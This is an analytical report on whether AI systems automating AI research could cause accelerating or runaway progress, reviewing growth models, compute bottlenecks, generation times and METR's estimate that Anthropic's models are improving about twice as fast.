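| 10 | 48 | 9.2 |

The forecasts differ because Jones's equation represents the state of research by a single number, A. When agents raise A, ideas become harder to find for everyone by the same proportion. The equation doesn't account for the agents having used up most of the improvements they could find, so the larger workforce keeps speeding up research for as long as it exists.

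The apple-picking model predicts only one boost from each generation because it counts the improvements within the agents' reach separately. The AI Futures Model uses a single number, software efficiency, for the state of research, so Cunningham and Shetty doubt that it could reproduce some of this behaviour, even though it accounts for research taste.

A quick succession of better agents could still look like a lasting acceleration. If λ increases from 0.6 to 0.99, the limit rises from 9.2 to 46 units of human work. Each new generation that halves the share of improvements it cannot make raises the limit by another 6.9 units.

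At λ = 1 the limit disappears. The agent term becomes r_A·x_A, which has the same form as the human term, so agents act as additional researchers. Replacement models are therefore the special case of the apple-picking model in which agents can find everything that humans can. The main disagreement is about when, if ever, agents will reach λ = 1 and what happens before then.

Cunningham and Shetty think neither family of models fits the present well. Speed-up models leave out the discoveries that agents already make on their own, and replacement models assume that agents can replace human researchers, which they cannot yet do. A single number, A, could still be a good approximation if each increase in A expanded what agents can discover by a predictable amount, because A would then also measure how much they had left to find.

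### How researchers estimate the returns

Published estimates are hard to compare because authors use the letter r and the word "return" to mean different things. The last column assumes s is 0.7 and b is 0.5.

| Source | What it measures | In Jones's terms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, r | Doublings of software per doubling of total research effort | s/b, if effort grows steadily | 1.4 |
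| Cunningham and colleagues, "return to R&D" | Growth of efficiency divided by growth of research effort | s/b | 1.4 |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r | The power of A in the equation with AI labour | 1+s−b | 1.2 |
| Cunningham and Shetty, r_H and r_A | How fast humans or agents search | No equivalent | None |

Values of 1.2 and 1.4 can therefore describe the same research process. In the replacement models, the threshold is 1 for both versions of r. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the return is one of three factors, so a return above 1 is not enough by itself.

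Researchers usually estimate the return by comparing how fast efficiency has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson report estimates from Epoch AI for five areas:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
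| Solving logic puzzles called satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, but plausible values of r for vision range from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold. They mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which r for language models was at least as high. The vision estimate measures how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of agents that a set of chips can run depends on how much compute each agent uses.

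Several models rely on the same evidence. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, look more closely at the initial speed-up from full automation and at how far software could improve. They say that their work and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

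The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Epoch AI's vision estimate uses the number of researchers in the field, while Cunningham and colleagues also include the computing power that companies use for experiments. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, the return is ln(3)/ln(2), or about 1.6, but it falls to 1 if effort is measured by total research inputs and those also triple. Estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies range from doubling to tripling each year, and they count all employees, not just researchers.

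Estimates of progress vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, from a 2024 study of pretraining. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for AI development as a whole. With a tenfold gain and their other figures unchanged, the return would be about 2.1, and each extra point of capability would have to add only 7% to research effort. The 9% they calculate for recent models would exceed that threshold. With the 2.5-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for pretraining large models, the threshold would be 18%.

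Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running agents for research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than the threefold rate Cunningham and colleagues assume, and efficiency growth has not sped up to match, the return is lower than they estimate.

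The method also assumes steady growth. It would therefore be least reliable during the kind of acceleration that researchers want to detect.

### Could experiments settle the question?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) call for new evidence. The causes of progress are hard to separate in historical data because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

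Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could vary labour and computing power separately by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, then compare the teams' progress. That would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

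The objection remains that experiments run before full automation cannot settle what happens after it. In the apple-picking equation, the agents' contribution levels off at λ = 0.6 but not at λ = 1, where agents can find everything. Finding that today's agents get stuck is therefore poor evidence about whether agents at λ = 1 would too.

Early experiments can still answer part of the question. Researchers could repeat the same test with each generation of agents to see whether reach is rising towards 1 or levelling off. They could also use human research to estimate b, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. But b might differ for improvements that no human could find, and researchers could measure that only with agents able to find them.

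People who raise the objection may still support doing the experiments now, because working out a good design takes time. A company that already has a design could run the experiment quickly when its agents come close to doing all of the research.

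## How far do computing power and training time limit the loop?

An agent that proposes a better training method still has to test it, which takes chips. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and its researchers already have 100 ideas worth testing. If agents raise the number of ideas to 10,000, the company can still run only 100 experiments a week, so the extra ideas help only if someone can pick out better ones before testing them.

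Agents as good as expert researchers would greatly increase the supply of research labor without adding any chips for experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

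### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research effort, with computing power K and labour L given equal weight, is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, and the scarcer one sets the total. If σ is infinite, either can fully replace the other. In the table, K, L and research effort all start at 1, then labour (L) grows while K stays at 1.

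| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 501 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many agents a company runs. The ceiling may still be high. If it were six times the normal speed, a year of research would take two months. But once effort stops growing, it can no longer make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

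Small differences in σ greatly change the estimated speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a case in which unlimited AI labour speeds up progress about 30 times. It also discusses an argument from Epoch AI that uses a σ of 0.7, taken from labour and capital in American manufacturing. That value would limit the speed-up to about six times. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

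The formula may also fail over very large changes. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, it implies that unlimited chips would make today's researchers only six times as effective. It would have implied the same sixfold limit on the gains from all later hardware if someone had applied it when chips were thousands of times slower.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Companies tend to use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures the strength of that response. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and compute per employee rises by 2% in response, σ is 2.

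With raw computing power as the input, they found a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace chips. They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its leading models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the benefit of using smaller experiments. If models a thousandth of the full size give equally informative results, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

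The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the leading model needs 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the decade, wages fell as a share of spending. If the relevant input is raw compute, companies were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if labor and compute were substitutes. If it is frontier experiments, companies were spending more on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not do without it.

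The choice between the versions changes what the loop needs in order to accelerate. In terms of the duplication exponent s and the fishing-out exponent b from Jones's growth equation, the conditions are:

| σ | Condition for acceleration with a fixed supply of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | s > b |
| Exactly 1 | s × labour's share of research effort > b |
| Below 1 | b < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

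Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because it would allow human researchers alone to produce an explosion. The middle case is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill find that if computing power has a two-thirds share, the effective return to research falls about threefold, to below 1.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly one to three, and applied it to every company and year. This keeps the number of frontier experiments in their data constant, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant over the decade,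 but it would if the true ratio changed.

The higher estimate is less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They report that labour and raw compute remained substitutes in every check, but a different way of calculating compute prices gave a σ of 0.89, and values below 1 indicate complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, but the error margin includes values well below 1.

Newer work has not settled the question. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still cited this study as the evidence on σ and called it inconclusive. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

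### The time each generation takes

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for each generation of AI to be ready before that generation can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay by treating improvement as a series of steps, rather than as continuous, as the usual growth equations do. The nth step takes a generation time T_n.

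Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only under two conditions:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound as the number of generations increases.

If each generation of AI takes at least some fixed minimum time to produce, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total on that date is still finite, however large the gains.

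For capability to become infinite by a finite date, the time per generation also has to shrink quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no such date. If it takes 1/2^n years, infinitely many generations fit into one year, and capability would become infinite even if each generation added only the same small amount.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985). Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and they themselves run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

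2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed would become infinite after four years. Now suppose each new generation takes at least three months, or at least a year, to design and build.

| Time since the start | No minimum | At least 3 months | At least 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times | 8 times |
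| 5 years | – | 512 times | 16 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times | 32 times |

With a three-month minimum per generation, speed never becomes infinite but still grows 16-fold a year. Growth could be faster if each generation brought a larger gain than the last. If successive three-month generations multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, capability would be 1,024 times as high after one year and about 69 billion times as high after two. Capability would eventually outpace any exponential but remain finite at every date.

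Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time needed to develop each generation of AI. If each generation brings the same percentage gain, growth would accelerate as development times fell, then hold at a fast steady rate once they reached the minimum. It would eventually level off as AI approached some other limit. The acceleration could therefore end while many improvements were still possible.

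This result rules out an outcome that few researchers expected. Ord points out that AI that simply made progress ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers. The generation time is more useful for checking forecasts of what happens before any limit is reached.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation if only the difficulty of finding ideas held it back. In their calculation, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Training a frontier model, however, can take three months or more. One training run could deliver several doublings at once, but the new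 model cannot help with research until it is ready.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that training time could be a bottleneck and say there is no direct evidence on how serious it would be. Better methods might shorten training, because a company that doubles training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, but only by using the gain to save time instead of improving the model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration somewhat without preventing it. Ord's argument suggests that this conclusion can hold only until training runs stop getting shorter.

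### Where a loop could run first

A loop is likely to appear first in harnesses, low-level code and other parts that agents can test quickly, because harness changes take seconds while full-size pretraining takes months. AIDE², for example, produced 99 rewrites of a research agent in eight days.

A loop with a short generation time can also run out of improvements quickly. If each day's gain from improving a harness were a tenth smaller than the previous day's, half of the total gain would come in the first week. The loop might then stall until a new model arrived, in which case pretraining would limit the overall rate of improvement even if agents spent most of their time on faster work.

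A company could avoid some of the wait for long pretraining runs by repeatedly improving an existing model through later training. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround but say it is unclear how far it can go. In the alignment experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents could train a small model and get a score after about half an hour. Ord suggests that regulators could require AI companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and later training, which would show whether the slow steps are getting shorter.

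### The case for "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development without causing runaway acceleration. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that friction will grow as companies add agents and computing power, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

Agents work best on narrow targets, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. An agent can lower a model's prediction error, but users may not find the model more useful. Lambert says more than 90% of the challenge in later training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, which used automatic search to design models and choose their settings, caused excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed Lambert's own job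 as a researcher.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running agents in parallel. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, let alone 300 or 400. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of the work can be divided among N workers and the rest must happen in sequence,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

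If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, 4 agents finish the whole job 3.1 times as fast as one agent, 40 finish it 8.2 times as fast, and 400 finish it 9.8 times as fast. No number of agents can finish it more than 10 times as fast, because the other 10% of the work can't be divided.

The economist Phil Trammell develops this objection further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In Jones's equation with s at 0.7, a million times as many researchers would make progress 16,000 times as fast. Trammell considers such extrapolation implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds. Likewise, more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten an experiment in which each calculation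 depends on the previous one.

Better tools for dividing and combining work can raise this limit. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computing power productively. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI research labour grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion could come later, or growth could settle at a higher but steady rate. Copies of an agent can share code and results without years of training, so automation might bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together.

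Hardly anyone has studied how high the limit is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

Finally, Lambert argues that AI systems become harder to improve as they become more complex. Lambert borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next more difficult. The supporting evidence is that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI because patent counts do not measure how much each invention improved a technology, and nineteenth-century researchers had no machines that could take over their work.

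### Choosing better experiments and making them smaller

Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. Agents could ease it by choosing experiments better than people do. In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, the best model matched the strongest experts' results with less than half the GPU time, which for that kind of work is like having more than twice as many chips. But every experiment ran on a single GPU, so the result does not show that agents can choose well when one test needs thousands of chips.

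Lambert's objections may apply less to future systems than to current ones. A reader made this point in reply to an earlier Interconnects essay about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. The reader expected AI with superhuman coding skills to speed up AI research only about threefold. The scenario's much larger speed-ups come from AI that is better than humans at AI research as a whole, including the judgement that Lambert thinks agents lack. So people could accept Lambert's account of coding agents and still disagree about how soon AI with better research skills will follow.

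Smaller experiments could save even more computing power. A central question in Henry Josephson's Epoch AI guest post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether the most important improvements on small models also work on large ones. Researchers already train models of several small sizes and extend the trend to predict how a larger one will perform. If agents learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many, and x in Whitfill and Wu's formula would rise tenfold. The gain would happen only once unless agents kept finding ways to shrink experiments.

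Some improvements are hard to detect in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency has risen 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest. Testing at several small sizes can help if an improvement's advantage visibly grows with model size, but not if the advantage appears only in much larger models.

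Agents that rely on small tests could still find changes such as the Muon training rule, but they would be more likely to miss something like the transformer, which helps relatively little at small scale.

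## Is AI speeding up AI research inside the companies?

AI companies run agents on their own training code, using better models and far more chips than outside researchers have. If the agents help much, the companies' models should be improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast.

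According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not try them itself.

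The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. It compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most, but not all, of the METR team agreed on a factor of about two.

### Where the estimate comes from

The public part of the evidence is scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025.

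| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how METR assumes the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability shows why this matters. It assumes that

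chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ability − difficulty)))

where k is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so the index has to estimate both from the same answers. If the hardest questions are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

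METR gives two possible reasons for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is too low. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison.

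Further progress will be harder to measure because the best models already score near the top on many tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has the same difficulty with public models.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 and other causes about 0.2.

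The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A change in training methods could also explain much of the speed-up. In a series of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and nostalgebraist thinks this may be the same change, arriving later.

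Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this argument. In April, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress: its own index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. It fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

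So progress can roughly double in pace for reasons other than agents doing research, since people developed reasoning models when agents were still too weak to help much. The public scores don't distinguish nostalgebraist's explanation from METR's, because both are compatible with a single change to a steeper straight line. METR relied on other evidence to conclude that AI was the main cause by October, and Anthropic redacted its reasons.

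### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have no figures for individual stages of training and cannot tell whether AI mainly helps with pretraining, later training or something else.

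Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's public estimate was lower than its private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97.

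Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. The company has to judge whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

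Earlier evidence from Anthropic was weaker. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

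### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) estimates how much faster this makes researchers. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model,

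researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and discussion. Another elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well it does so, this time between code and other work rather than labour and chips. Kwa found that σ hardly matters when code output rises eightfold. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. A smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output if code is a good substitute, because researchers then also spend more of their time coding.

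That stability does not hold at higher output. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. The table applies Kwa's formula to both increases.

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up from 8 times the code | Speed-up from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
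| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12 |

The newer figure therefore does little to narrow down how much faster researchers have become. It may also include more code that nobody needed. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's tasks as a diagram, which people would never have written by hand. AI can also use more lines to do the same job. Allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate for the second quarter to around two, but Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the method.

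Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, research would go about 1.7 times as fast if researchers worked 2.5 times as fast, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its pace.

Staff report much larger gains. In a March survey, the median answer was that AI made them four times as productive. In informal Slack polls, their average answer in October was about 12 times. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean the company would be as happy with AI's help as with having every technical employee do four hours of work per hour without AI. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that AI was that useful. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In a METR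 study from early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

### The share of research that AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate.

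If people did as much research as before and Claude's 26% was additional, total research would be about 35% larger. But if Claude did work that people would otherwise have done, the total might be no larger. Claude may also have taken over the easiest projects first, so it could have contributed less than 26% of the progress.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

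A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict the October report. If research is getting harder, AI's help may be keeping the index rising at the same rate as before.

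### Cotra's case for compounding

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that METR's result implies a much larger speed-up of researchers, which could soon compound. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. Suppose algorithms and training compute each supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total pace (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

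Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips does not change, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires researchers to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The Slack polls gave a similar figure, 12 times, but METR treats them as very loose evidence.

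The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a researcher speed-up of about three before allowing for harder ideas. Across METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9, it gives 1.4 to 23. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up.

Cotra then expects better AI to speed up researchers further, and faster researchers to produce still better AI. A "naive extrapolation" of this would lead to superintelligence within a year. The assessment offers some support. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted evidence.

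The extrapolation is demanding because, as Cotra herself notes, new ideas get harder to find. In the standard growth equation, research effort has to grow twice as fast to keep progress at twice its old rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effort used to triple each year, so it would now have to triple twice a year, a ninefold increase. If new staff and chips still supply one tripling, AI must supply the other. If labour and chips matter equally, AI would have to multiply researchers' speed by nine every year, from ten times their old speed now to 90 times next year, to keep progress from gradually slowing again.

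The multiple that staff reported rose from four in March to 12 in October, a growth rate of about 6.6-fold a year. At face value, this growth is not quite enough to maintain a doubled pace, let alone to accelerate. The two polls asked different questions in different ways, so the comparison is inconclusive, but the polls by themselves do not support an explosion.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

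In September, six weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, so large gains in AI's scores bring much smaller gains in research. Each further step also takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their pace. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the available data, but still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

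Google DeepMind's steady index fits this account, but METR's assessment is harder to reconcile with it. In a loop with a tenth to a fifth of the required strength, each gain produces a further gain 10% to 20% as large, so the further gains add up to only 11% to 25% of the original gain. METR estimates that AI added about 0.8 to a pace that would otherwise be 1.2, an increase of 67%.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the multiplier in the dynamic apple-picking model. This multiplier has to be at least 1 for the loop to keep going without outside help. If the feedback has settled into a steady pattern, the multiplier equals AI's share of total progress. If only one round of feedback has come through so far, it equals AI's contribution divided by the contribution from everything else. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of the speed-up in each case.

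| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | AI's contribution | Multiplier if the pattern is steady | Multiplier after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 1.14 |

METR's central estimate therefore implies a stronger loop than Naam's, but the loop would still die out without human research and more chips. Only the highest estimate gives a multiplier above 1, and only if the feedback has just begun. These numbers apply to the past year, and the multiplier could rise as agents take over more of the work.

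### One jump per generation, or a lasting change?

When new generations of agents arrive often, the one-time jumps that the static apple-picking model predicts look like a lasting change of rate.

Suppose that without agents, capability would rise 15 points a year. In one case, each new generation of agents quickly finds improvements worth 5 points and then finds no more. In the other, agents permanently double the rate to 30 points a year. If a new generation arrives every four months, capability rises 30 points a year in both cases. The difference appears only when a generation is late, because progress then slows in the first case but not in the second.

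| Months since the last new generation | Gain if agents give one jump | Gain if agents double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 | 30 |

People have already debated whether Anthropic's data show a single large jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The newer unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes that reading much less plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits well.

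A jump at Mythos would not confirm the apple-picking model, though, because it may happen simply because Mythos is larger. The apple-picking model predicts jumps that come from what each generation of agents discovers. A lasting change in rate does not refute it either. METR found that AI was mostly helping people do research and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In the apple-picking model, such help raises the rate at which people search, so its effect lasts. Jumps should become visible only once agents make many of the discoveries themselves.

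An index with one score per model cannot show how the pace of progress changes between models. Anthropic could record each week how much computing power its current training methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. Comparing that record with the dates when staff got access to new agents would show whether progress surges and then fades, or stays fast. The company should date each improvement by when engineers accept it, because some improvements may take longer than others to appear in a model. dprkay guesses that changes to pretraining take three to six months longer to appear than changes to later training.

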